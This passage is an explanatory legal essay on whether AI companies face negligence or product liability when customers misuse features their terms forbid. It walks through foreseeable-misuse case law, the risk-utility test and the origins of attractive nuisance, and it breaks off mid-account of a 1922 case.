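# Foreseeable misuse and attractive nuisance: are AI makers liable for uses their terms forbid?

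## What is the legal problem with AI features that invite forbidden uses?

Companies that sell AI services publish terms of use, the contract and policies that set out what customers may and may not do. Some of these companies also sell features that make a forbidden use easy, and a few advertise those features in ways that hint at it. When someone is hurt as a result, the dispute falls mostly under tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, long before AI existed. Courts have not settled how far its rules on careless conduct and dangerous products apply to a company whose customer did what the terms prohibit.

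Take an imaginary case. A company launches an image editor and advertises it as "unrestricted". Its terms of use forbid sexual images of real people. The company did not build the AI model inside the editor; it licenses the model from a developer. A customer uploads a photograph of a colleague, asks for a version without clothes, gets one in seconds and sends it round the office. The colleague has never used the editor and never agreed to any terms. She could try to sue the customer, the company or the developer. (The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, raise a real version of this problem, and a later section covers them.)

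The colleague's easiest claim is against the customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists intentional infliction of emotional distress among the intentional torts and describes it as extreme and outrageous conduct meant to cause severe mental anguish. Passing a fake nude round an office fits that description fairly well. But the customer may be anonymous, sixteen, or unable to pay damages, so the colleague has reason to consider suing the companies that supplied the tool.

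However, *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of six generative AI services, found that every set made users liable for both their inputs and the outputs, and that no provider accepted liability for either. Those terms bind the customer, but the colleague never agreed to them. A company also owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and as an article in Lawfare explains, that duty does not come from contract.

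### The elements of negligence

The colleague would probably start with a negligence claim against the company. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (2001), noted that negligence has four elements in nearly every state. Splitting causation in two makes the elements easier to follow and gives five: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and harm. The plaintiff, the person suing, has to prove all of them.

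Duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. Its usual modern statement is in the Restatement, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute that courts may adopt. Under Section 7 of the volume on physical and emotional harm, which the law firm Whitfield & Eddy reprints in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, a person ordinarily has this duty when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm". A court can make an exception for a whole class of cases for policy reasons.

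The word "physical" weakens the colleague's negligence claim, because her injury is humiliation and maybe a lost job. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing emotional or purely economic injury only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan thinks this leaves a gap in the law. In one of his examples, a careless developer releases a model that foreseeably talks to a child in a highly sexual way and causes severe distress, yet under existing doctrine the developer owes the child no duty. He wants courts to widen the duty. Until they do, the colleague's claim could fail at the first element, duty, regardless of how much the company knew or how it advertised.

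If the claim survives, she must show breach, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. She would point to the advertising, the missing filter and any complaints the company had ignored. Foreseeability is now also important at this stage, because the Third Restatement, which the Institute adopted in 2010, moved it from the duty question to breach (Steenson 2023). The move matters because judges decide duty, while juries usually decide breach. In a state that keeps the older arrangement, a judge can end the case by ruling that nobody could have foreseen the misuse.

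To prove factual cause, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the company's conduct. The company will answer that the customer could have made the same picture with another editor, which is a fair point only if other editors really were as permissive. Courts do not always require strict proof here. Ramakrishnan cites Judge Guido Calabresi's opinion in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, which says that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

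Scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause, limits a defendant's responsibility to the kind of harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. The company will argue that the customer's own misconduct was the real cause, an argument covered later with crimes by users. Finally, harm means an injury of a kind the law recognises, so the earlier problem with humiliation arises again.

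### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

A negligence claim requires the plaintiff to show that someone was careless, but a strict liability claim does not. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbour has to pay in both cases, even after taking reasonable precautions.

American courts extended a version of this idea to products. Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) made a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user, even if the seller had taken all possible care. Most states adopted it. The Third Restatement's 1998 volume on products sorted defects into three kinds. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints both texts.

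A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a Texas case about a pickup truck whose rear axle came loose, the plaintiff had to show that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications in a way that made it unreasonably dangerous. AI cases will rarely involve this kind of defect. As Ramakrishnan points out, a manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, while a model's bad tendencies run through the whole product line. If the editor makes a fake nude of one colleague on request, it will presumably do the same with photos of other people.

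A design defect is a flaw in the plan that every unit shares. Under the 1998 Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For the editor, the obvious candidate is a filter that blocks requests to remove clothes from photographs of real people. Courts often decide such claims with a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger the safer design would have removed against that design's drawbacks. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, favors plaintiffs more than the Restatement does. Once the plaintiff proves that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the harm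 was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and how much usefulness the product would have lost.

Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than its ordinary user would expect. That test fits the colleague's case badly because the customer got the picture he expected. Ramakrishnan warns that a court could dismiss a claim like the colleague's for this reason, even though her safety and her reasonable expectations were at stake.

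The remaining kind is failure to warn, which means the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It does not help the colleague much either. Warning the customer that fake nudes hurt people would tell him nothing new, and warning the colleague would give her no way to protect herself.

"Strict" liability is partly a misnomer here, because design and warning claims both depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which makes them close to negligence in substance. But the jury in a products liability case looks at the finished product, while in a negligence case it looks at everything the company did. If the company's staff were supposed to review suspicious requests and missed hundreds of them, the company may have been careless even if the editor has no defect. Products liability also applies only to products, and courts have not settled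 whether AI software counts as one.

### Capability, feature and output

People who argue about cases like this one are often talking about different things. One is the model's general capability to alter photographs realistically, including photographs of human bodies. Another is the feature the company built on the model, with its interface, default settings, safeguards (measures that make misuse harder) and an advertisement containing the word "unrestricted". The third is a specific output, the picture of the colleague that the editor produced.

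K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law-firm alert, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers increasingly describe the AI system as the deployed product, meaning its interface, defaults, guardrails and marketing. They do this partly to avoid arguing over whether an output is protected speech. The approach worked at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

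A claim against the developer has to target the model's capability, which is harder. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. Hardly anyone would hold the developer liable simply because its model taught well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with telephones and laptops, whose makers are not liable for the crimes people plan on them.

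They also describe the component parts doctrine, which covers firms that supply one piece of a larger product. The supplier is liable if the component is itself defective, if integration makes it defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in the integration. In *Garcia*, the claim against Google went forward partly on that last ground. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations, including that Google helped integrate its models into the app. So in the imaginary case, it matters a good deal whether the developer only licensed its model or sent engineers to help build the editor.

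Capability, feature and output overlap. A developer can train a model to refuse requests, so part of the feature's safety lies in its component, the model. Wang and colleagues point out that once another firm has fine-tuned a model (trained it further for its own purposes), nobody can neatly separate the original part from the addition.

### Why "intended use" is hard to pin down

Much of products law starts from what a product is for, such as climbing in the case of a ladder. Older, task-specific AI systems also had a purpose, such as scoring loan applications, and their developers usually knew who would use them and how. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, since it can do many different tasks and go into many products. Developers train a language model largely by having it predict missing words, and its range of abilities is a by-product. Wang and colleagues conclude that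 many final uses are hard or impossible for the developer to foresee, and foreseeability is a basic limit on liability. Ramakrishnan agrees that the range of possible misuse is vast, and adds that this makes misuse hard to insure against.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2024 that liability should apply only to specific implementations built to meet particular customer needs, not to base models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to free developers from all liability for misuse they foreseeably enable. Wang and colleagues also decline to exempt developers, who keep control over the systems they release. Even Ng's position would not exempt the company in the imaginary case, because an image editor sold to the public is a specific implementation.

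Some misuses of a general model are foreseeable, even though nobody can list everything it might do. Sexual images of real people must be among the first things anyone would predict from an image editor sold as unrestricted, and the company named them in its own terms. The editor's "intended use" could be whatever the terms allow or whatever the advertisement suggests, and the two conflict. Courts faced this conflict long before AI, in cases about makers whose customers misused ordinary products.

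### What a court decides at each stage

Most AI rulings so far came early in their lawsuits, and they are easy to misread. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which is a list of allegations. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the facts alleged, even if true, would not support the claim. The judge hears no witnesses at this point. If the complaint alleges that the company knew customers were making nudes of real people, the judge assumes for this decision that it knew.

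If the claim survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask the judge to rule without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. At trial, a jury, or sometimes a judge, decides what happened and whether the plaintiff has proved every element. The losing side can appeal, but the higher court mostly looks for legal mistakes and does not hear the evidence again.

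No jury decided in *Garcia* whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let several others proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. The defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, according to the free-speech group FIRE's page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. News of a settlement followed in January 2026. Johnson (2025), who welcomes the trend towards treating apps as products, cautions in *From Dolls to Downloads* that most social media and chatbot cases had likewise only allowed plaintiffs to pursue their claims.

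Even a driver who wins at trial may lose the verdict on appeal. In the Texas truck case, a jury sided 11–1 with the driver, Tiburicio Ledesma, over a June 1999 crash and awarded him $215,380. The court of appeals affirmed, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given the jury an incomplete definition of a manufacturing defect.

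## When is a maker responsible for a product being used wrongly?

Manufacturers could once answer many misuse claims by pointing out what the product was for. When California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the court limited it to a product that was "unsafe for its intended use", as Kenneth Ross, a lawyer who advises manufacturers, recounts in *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine). Read strictly, that rule gave no claim to a child who drank furniture polish or a teenager burned when her friend poured cologne on a candle, because neither product was being used as intended. Between 1962 and 1980 several courts gave up the strict reading, and today the usual question is whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the use.

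### From intended use to foreseeable use

In November 1959 a mother was polishing furniture in her baby's bedroom. She left the bottle of polish on a bureau, at the end the baby could not reach, and went next door for four or five minutes. The boy, who was fourteen months old, pulled the cloth on the bureau into his cot, and the bottle came with it. He took off the cap, drank a little and died two days later. The polish was almost entirely petroleum distillate, and the makers' own chemists testified that a teaspoonful would kill a small child.

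In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway, Incorporated* (1962), the makers of a furniture polish argued that they were liable only for injuries during its intended use, which did not include drinking it. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Virginia law, rejected the argument and let the jury's verdict against them stand. It treated "intended use" as just a convenient way of asking what harm a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A manufacturer can normally assume that people will use its product for its purpose, but it must also consider where they will use it, including in homes with small children. Taken literally, the makers' rule would have limited their liability to damage to the furniture and injuries to the person polishing it.

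The makers also knew of at least 32 earlier cases in which people had swallowed the polish and developed chemical pneumonia, and ten of those people had died. The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could have found the danger foreseeable without this evidence, because a deadly liquid that looked as harmless as a soft drink was going into thousands of homes. But once a company knows that people are drinking its product and getting hurt, it can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The company that sells the imaginary image editor would have the same difficulty if it had a file of complaints about fake nudes.

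A few years after *Spruill*, which was about a missing warning, another federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to design. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He claimed that the car's solid steering shaft, which started just ahead of the front tyres, had made his injuries worse, not that the car had caused the crash. General Motors replied that cars are not made for colliding. It had a good precedent in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), where the Seventh Circuit held that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them.

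The Eighth Circuit, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. A company that knows this must take reasonable care to limit the injuries, but it need not build an accident-proof car and is liable only for the extra harm its design caused. Because the trial judge had ended the case before trial, the appeals court assumed the Corvair was defective without deciding the question, and sent the case back.

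A crash is not always misuse, since the injured driver may have done nothing wrong. The next case involved a much more foolish use of a product. On a warm night in June 1969, two teenage girls in a Maryland basement were discussing whether a Christmas-tree candle was scented, and agreed that it was not. Randy Williams, who was fifteen, said "Well, let's make it scented" and poured some of Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto the candle below the flame. It burst into flames and burned her friend Nancy Moran, seventeen, on the neck and chest. The cologne was about 82% alcohol and could ignite at roughly room temperature, but the bottle had no warning.

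A jury awarded Nancy $27,000. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and an intermediate court agreed, reasoning that Fabergé could not have foreseen anyone using cologne in this way. In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), the Maryland Court of Appeals, then the state's highest court, restored the verdict. It held that Fabergé only had to foresee that cologne in a home might come close enough to a flame to ignite, not that two teenagers would try to scent a candle with it. The test was whether the harm fell within a "general field of danger" that the company should have anticipated.

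Much depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. Someone pouring cologne on a candle sounds freakish, but the same accident sounds inevitable if it is described as cologne getting near a flame. Fabergé could point to 27 years of sales without an accident, which the Maryland Court of Appeals left for the jury to weigh. Judge O'Donnell accepted the general principles but dissented, noting that the cases the majority cited had evidence that the makers could have anticipated the particular use, such as the 32 earlier poisonings in *Spruill*.

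The misuse in *Moran* was foolish but legal, while Shelby Leleux's was also illegal. In June 1976, after a night of drinking, he drove his new Mercury Cougar along a Louisiana back road at more than 100 miles per hour. The tread came off a rear tyre, the car hit a concrete culvert, and he died. Goodyear had designed and tested those tyres for a maximum safe speed of about 85 miles per hour. When it ran the same type at 95 to 100 for half an hour, about one in ten failed. Ford, which made the Cougar, knew the car could exceed the tyres' safe speed. It warned in the owner's manual that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but did not tell drivers whether their car had them.

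Louisiana law made a manufacturer responsible for dangers in "normal use", and Ford argued that drunken speeding was not normal. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that the phrase covers every reasonably foreseeable use. Ford had put a 425-horsepower engine in a car it marketed to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to go over 85 miles per hour. The fact that speeding was illegal did not excuse Ford, because the judges thought it would be "blinking reality" to suppose that Ford did not expect its customers to break the speed limit now and then.

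That last point matters a lot for AI companies because their terms of use forbid the uses at issue, but not every court has agreed with it. The Eighth Circuit described a 1962 Texas case, *Muncy v. General Motors*, about an ignition switch that let a driver remove the key while the engine was running. State law forbade leaving a car unattended with the engine on. Without evidence to the contrary, the Texas court would not presume that General Motors should have expected people to break that law.

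The Seventh Circuit's 1967 decision in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* is even less helpful to a victim like the colleague. Someone injured in a high-speed collision sued the manufacturer, and the court, following *Evans*, found no duty to guard against the driver's misuse. General Motors did not even have to play down the car's power in its advertising to discourage a "wantonly negligent driver". Nobody alleged that the car had malfunctioned, whereas in *LeBouef* part of the product failed when the driver misused it. The danger in *Schemel* came from the driver. The image editor resembles the *Schemel* car because it does exactly what the customer wants. But *Schemel* rested on *Evans*, and both the Eighth Circuit and Maryland's high court have rejected the idea that collisions fall outside a car's intended use.

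Court decisions on foreseeability are hard to predict. Ross repeats cases that David Owen collected for his treatise on products liability. Courts found it foreseeable that someone would disable a machine's safety devices, but not that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They disagreed about whether it was foreseeable that someone would rock a soft-drink machine until it fell on them, or that a child would play with a petrol can that had no child-proof cap.

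### Four places where misuse enters a case

The Third Restatement's definitions of design defect, in Section 2(b), and failure to warn, in Section 2(c), cover only foreseeable risks. Ross writes that the comments to both parts extend the manufacturer's responsibility to foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), misuse, alteration and modification "are not discrete doctrines", and each can bear on several issues in the same lawsuit. Misuse is relevant to duty, defect, causation and the injured person's share of the fault.

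Duty is mainly an issue in negligence claims. *Evans* and *Schemel* each ended with a judge ruling that the manufacturer owed no duty to guard against the danger. A plaintiff can sometimes avoid this problem by suing in strict liability instead. In *Quinn v. GE* (2026), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of Maryland held that duty is not an element of a strict liability claim for defective design. The court distinguished such claims from negligence and failure-to-warn claims, where duty is still a question.

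When a court decides whether a product is defective, it counts only foreseeable risks against the product. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's standard jury instruction, *UJI 13-1403 NMRA* (2025), a supplier is not liable for an injury from misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. The plaintiff has to prove that the use was foreseeable. So a beer bottle is not defective just because it shatters against a utility pole, however severe the injury.

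A product can be defective without being the legal cause of an injury. In *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (Texas Supreme Court, 1994), a water tank truck had crashed after a rear tyre blew out. The plaintiffs won at trial on the claim that General Motors gave inadequate instructions for using the truck safely. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the accident would not have happened if people had followed the instructions the company did give.

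The person who misuses a product may also be someone other than the victim. In *Spruill*, the makers blamed the mother for leaving the bottle of polish in the room. The Fourth Circuit answered that another person's act does not excuse an original wrongdoer who should have foreseen it. A jury could find that a parent who didn't know the polish was lethal would be less careful with it. Crimes by users are a harder case, discussed later.

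Finally, the claimant's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. States differ on this more than on anything else in this area of law. Under the Virginia law in *Spruill*, a careless claimant got nothing, so the boy's father and two sisters shared $20,000 and his mother received none of it. Under Louisiana law in *LeBouef*, ordinary carelessness was no defence to strict liability. Ford would have had to show that Leleux knowingly accepted the danger of the tread coming off. Many states now compare the parties' fault and reduce the award to match. Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a harsher rule, under which unforeseeable misuse bars recovery completely if it caused the injury. A defence lawyer will therefore try to show that the misuse was unforeseeable before arguing about percentages of fault.

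None of this reduces the colleague's claim, since she never used the editor. The company could still cite the customer's misuse in arguing about duty, defect and causation, but it could not treat his fault as hers.

### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

Manufacturers often respond to a known misuse by warning against it. That can be enough, but only if the warning is adequate and no reasonable design would have removed the danger.

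The polish in *Spruill* had a warning that it "may be harmful if swallowed, especially by children," but this appeared among the directions for use, in letters about a quarter the height of the fire warning, which was in red capitals an eighth of an inch high. The mother read the fire warning and skipped the rest because she knew how to use furniture polish. The Fourth Circuit held that a warning must be likely to catch a reasonable person's attention and must give a fair idea of how serious the danger is, and that a jury could find this one did neither. The label said only that the polish "may be harmful," although a teaspoon could kill a child. The makers could not blame the mother for failing to read the warning, because the law treated an inadequate warning as no warning.

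Courts consider where a warning appears as well as what it says. In June 2025, a federal judge in Florida wrote in *Benavides v. Tesla* that a warning may be defective because of its location, and that the mere existence of warnings in an owner's manual does not settle whether they are adequate. Ross quotes the ruling in *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions* (In Compliance Magazine). An AI company's terms of use, if treated as a warning, may have the same problem.

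A Texas case involved a tyre with an excellent warning. Roberto Martinez was mounting the 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A red and yellow label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned against ever doing this. It also had instructions to use a mounting machine or a safety cage and not to lean over the tyre. Martinez followed none of them. He assumed that the sizes matched because he had taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, and his employer had not given him a working mounting machine.

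Martinez argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger steel bead, the part of a tyre that grips the rim. He did not complain about the label. Goodrich's bead had a splice that could break while someone inflated the tyre on the wrong rim. Another tyre company had described the weakness in a 1955 patent application, and B.F. Goodrich's testing department knew by 1976 that mismatched tyres would explode. Competitors began switching to a single continuous strand in 1977. Goodrich adopted that strand in a related line of tyres in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that injured Martinez.

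In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that a Goodrich tyre was defective. Goodrich had relied on a comment in the Second Restatement, which says a product is not defective if it carries an adequate warning and is safe when the user follows it. The court refused to adopt that comment and followed the Third Restatement, which requires a company to design a risk out of a product when it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the risk in place. People may never see a warning, may not be paying attention, or may not care enough to obey it. One of Goodrich's engineers agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings because everyone who handles the tyre encounters its design.

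The dissenting judges would have found the tyre reasonably safe because of its label, and they noted that few mismatch accidents had involved tyres with that label. The majority thought this was relevant and might have persuaded many juries, but held only that a good warning does not automatically end the case. Juries still weigh the warning along with other factors, and it may be enough when nobody can offer a reasonable safer design.

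Indiana comes close to the opposite rule. By statute, sellers have a defence if the claimant or anyone else misused the product in a way the seller did not reasonably expect. In a 2023 case that Ross describes, *Superior Oil Company v. Labno-Fritchley*, a man died after using a flame on an empty drum. The drum's label had a warning that it could still explode and an instruction not to cut it with a flame. The Indiana Court of Appeals ruled that the seller could not reasonably have expected this misuse, which defeated the claim.

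That reasoning is hard to accept at face value, because a company that prints "do not cut this drum with a flame" has presumably thought of somebody doing so. Ross, who usually defends manufacturers, says it is obviously foreseeable that some users will ignore warnings, and notes that a warning might count as an admission that the company foresaw the conduct. The Indiana rule makes more sense as a judgment about who should bear the loss when the user could have prevented the accident by following a clear instruction. That judgment is much less convincing when the loss falls on a bystander who had no instruction to follow.

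Regulators sometimes go further than courts in holding makers responsible for misuse. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission sued Leachco, the maker of an infant lounger, after several babies died when their parents used it against its warnings. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents Leachco, objects that the agency identified no defect except that parents might misuse the lounger, and that this reasoning could condemn every product on the market. The objection has some force, since almost any product can kill someone who uses it badly enough. It has much less force in a private lawsuit under the Third Restatement, where a plaintiff claiming a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design was available.

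### Dangers too obvious to need a warning

Manufacturers do not have to warn people about dangers everyone knows. The Maryland Court of Appeals quoted an earlier ruling that nobody has to explain that a knife will cut, a hammer will mash a thumb or a stove will burn a finger. A comment to Section 2 of the Third Restatement explains that warnings about obvious risks add little safety and, when they crowd a label, lead people to ignore the useful ones. If reasonable people could disagree about whether the risk was obvious, the jury decides.

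As with foreseeability, whether a danger is obvious often depends on how specifically one describes it. Ford argued in *LeBouef* that everyone knows speeding is dangerous, and that Leleux, an amateur stock-car racer, knew it better than most. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the general hazards of speed were obvious to him, but he had no particular reason to know that the tread would peel off a nearly new tyre at a speed the car could easily reach.

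The obviousness of a danger is a much weaker defense for a manufacturer when the claim is about design. *Evans* excused General Motors from making a car "more" safe where the danger was obvious to all. Texas rejects that approach, and its Supreme Court repeated in *Martinez* that a jury can find a design defective even if the danger is open and obvious, provided there was a reasonable safer alternative. Treating design claims differently from warning claims seems right. Everybody knows that a power saw cuts fingers, so another warning sticker will not prevent many injuries, but a blade guard might. Similarly, a claim that the image editor needed a filter can survive even though a warning to the customer would have been pointless.

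### The risk-utility comparison

Courts use the risk-utility test to decide whether a safer design was worth having. *Larsen* and *Moran* describe much the same test in negligence terms, where courts weigh the probability and seriousness of the harm against the burden of the precautions that would avoid it. This was easy in *Moran* because a flammability warning required only a little more printing on a label. Design changes cost more and can make a product less useful, so courts need to compare their benefits and drawbacks more carefully.

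For example, a small child who finds an adult's disposable cigarette lighter is a foreseeable user but not an intended one. The child cannot read, so warnings work only through the parents. An obvious safer design is a mechanism that adults can operate but most small children cannot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mechanism adds 5 cents to the cost of each lighter. It also makes the lighter a little more annoying to use, and adults would pay 2 cents to avoid the annoyance. Without it, one lighter in a million leads to a serious fire that a small child starts, and the average fire does $200,000 of harm, counting injuries and deaths as well as property. The expected harm is therefore $200,000 divided by a million, or 20 cents per lighter. If the mechanism prevents 60% of these fires, it avoids 12 cents of harm for 7 cents of cost and inconvenience. Written out, a company should add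 a safeguard when:

cost of the safeguard + usefulness lost < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

On these numbers, the mechanism costs 7 cents per lighter, including the inconvenience to customers, and prevents 12 cents of harm, so a lighter without it fails the test. A company selling 100 million lighters a year would spend $5 million and impose $2 million of inconvenience on its customers to avoid $12 million of harm. Modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

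| Invented case | Cost per lighter | Usefulness lost | Harm avoided | Is the mechanism worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 5 cents | 2 cents | 12 cents | Yes |
| Mechanism prevents only 30% of fires | 5 cents | 2 cents | 6 cents | No |
| Many adults struggle to use it | 5 cents | 8 cents | 12 cents | No |

The comparison is between the lighter with the proposed safeguard and the lighter without it. Weighing all the good that lighters do against all the fires they start would be a mistake, because almost any popular product would pass that test even if it lacked a cheap safeguard. A lighter worth a dollar to its owner that causes 20 cents of expected harm, for example, passes easily. The right question is whether the manufacturer was right or wrong to leave out the particular feature the plaintiff proposes, which the model jury charge of the New Jersey courts, quoting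 Owen, calls a "micro-balance".

By the same arithmetic, a warning does not settle a design claim. Suppose a label telling parents to keep the lighter away from children prevents 5% of the fires at almost no cost. The company should print it, but 19 cents of expected harm remain. The mechanism would still remove 60% of that, about 11 cents, at a cost of 7 cents.

Real juries rarely get figures this exact, because the probability of a rare accident is uncertain, people disagree about putting a price on a child's life, and each side hires experts who favour its own numbers. A safer design can also create new dangers. Goodrich argued that a tyre with the stronger bead would survive mounting on the wrong rim and then explode on the road. The Texas Supreme Court agreed that a plaintiff must show safety benefits foreseeably greater than all the costs of the new design, including any loss of usefulness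 or safety elsewhere. For an image editor, the main drawback of a filter would probably be that it blocks legitimate requests by mistake, such as edits to swimwear photographs or medical pictures.

Not every state would ask the jury to make this comparison for a lighter. The lighter makers BIC and Wilkinson Sword have defended lawsuits in this area, including *Griggs v. BIC*, *Todd v. Société BIC* and *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword*. The choice of legal test can decide such a claim before a jury compares anything. If a court considers only intended users, the maker can answer that it sold the lighter to adults. If the court asks what an ordinary consumer expects, the maker can answer that the lighter produced a flame, as the buyer expected. A court that excuses obvious dangers would also rule for the maker, since everyone knows that lighters start fires. Under a risk-utility test that counts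 foreseeable users, the child's family has a serious case on the same facts.

Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favour of the risk-utility test. The Third Restatement rejects consumer expectations as the standard for design, although they remain one of the factors a jury may weigh. Pennsylvania courts are not bound by that choice because the state's high court declined to adopt the Third Restatement in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*, though it acknowledged that some of the Restatement's principles had informed its decision.

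Legislators and regulators can also make the comparison once for a whole industry. The United States has had a safety standard for child-resistant lighters since 1994. Under Section 4 of the Third Restatement, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the maker's favour but does not normally end the case. In *Larsen*, General Motors argued that car safety should be left to the federal standards Congress had authorised in 1966. The Eighth Circuit pointed to a clause in the 1966 statute under which a manufacturer that meets every federal standard can still be liable at common law.

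## What is attractive nuisance, and can it apply to AI?

Under the doctrine of attractive nuisance, a landowner may owe care to trespassing children who are likely to be drawn to a dangerous artificial condition on the land, such as an abandoned swimming pool. An AI feature that tempts people to misuse it resembles such a condition less than it first appears to, mainly because courts created the doctrine as an exception to the rule that landowners owed trespassers almost nothing.

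### Traps, carts and turntables

American judges based the doctrine partly on an English case, *Townsend v. Wathen* (1808). A man had set traps on his own land and baited them with strong-smelling meat, which drew in his neighbour's dogs. The court held that he had no right to do this. Lord Ellenborough saw no difference between drawing an animal into a trap by an instinct it could not resist and putting it there by force.

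In 1841 another English court applied similar reasoning to a case involving a child. In *Lynch v. Nurdin*, a seven-year-old boy climbed onto a cart left unattended in the street, and fell. The court held that the cart's owner could be liable because the boy had followed a natural impulse to play, even though he had no right to be on the cart.

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Company v. Stout* (1873), which concerned a railway turntable, a rotating platform for turning locomotives. Six-year-old Henry Stout and two older boys wandered towards a railway depot in a Nebraska hamlet and decided to play on the turntable. Its latch had broken and nobody had replaced it. The other boys set the turntable moving, Henry tried to climb on, and the moving rail crushed his foot against the end of the fixed rail.

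A jury awarded him $7,500. The Court let the verdict stand, although it called the evidence "not strong" and the negligence "slight". A railway employee had seen boys playing there before and told them to stop, but he never reported it to anyone in charge of the table. Jurors could conclude that the railway should therefore have expected children. They could also conclude that a new latch, which weighed eight or ten pounds and cost very little, would have kept such small boys from moving the table.

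Justice Hunt treated the case as ordinary carelessness, with a foreseeable accident and a cheap precaution. He did not mention luring, and he spent little time on why a railway owed a trespasser any care. Two years later, the Minnesota Supreme Court offered a reason in *Kefee v. Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Co.* (1875, often spelled *Keffe*). Another boy had hurt himself on another turntable, and the railway argued that he was a trespasser. Judge Young answered that the railway had drawn him there. What an express invitation is to an adult, he wrote, "the temptation of an attractive plaything is to a child of tender years." He relied on the baited traps in *Townsend* for support.

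In Young's view, the railway had to take ordinary care because it allegedly knew that the turntable was dangerous when unfastened and that many children played on it. But a railway did not have to make its land a safe playground, and it owed no duty to children it had no reason to expect.

In 1922 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took the invitation theory more literally, with a harsh result. A chemical company had torn down its sulphuric acid plant on the edge of Iola, Kansas, and left the cellar open. By July 1916 the cellar had filled with water that looked clear but, as the company knew, contained sulphuric acid and zinc sulphate. Two brothers aged eight and eleven, whose family was camping some distance away, went into the water and died of poisoning. Their parents won at trial and on the first appeal.

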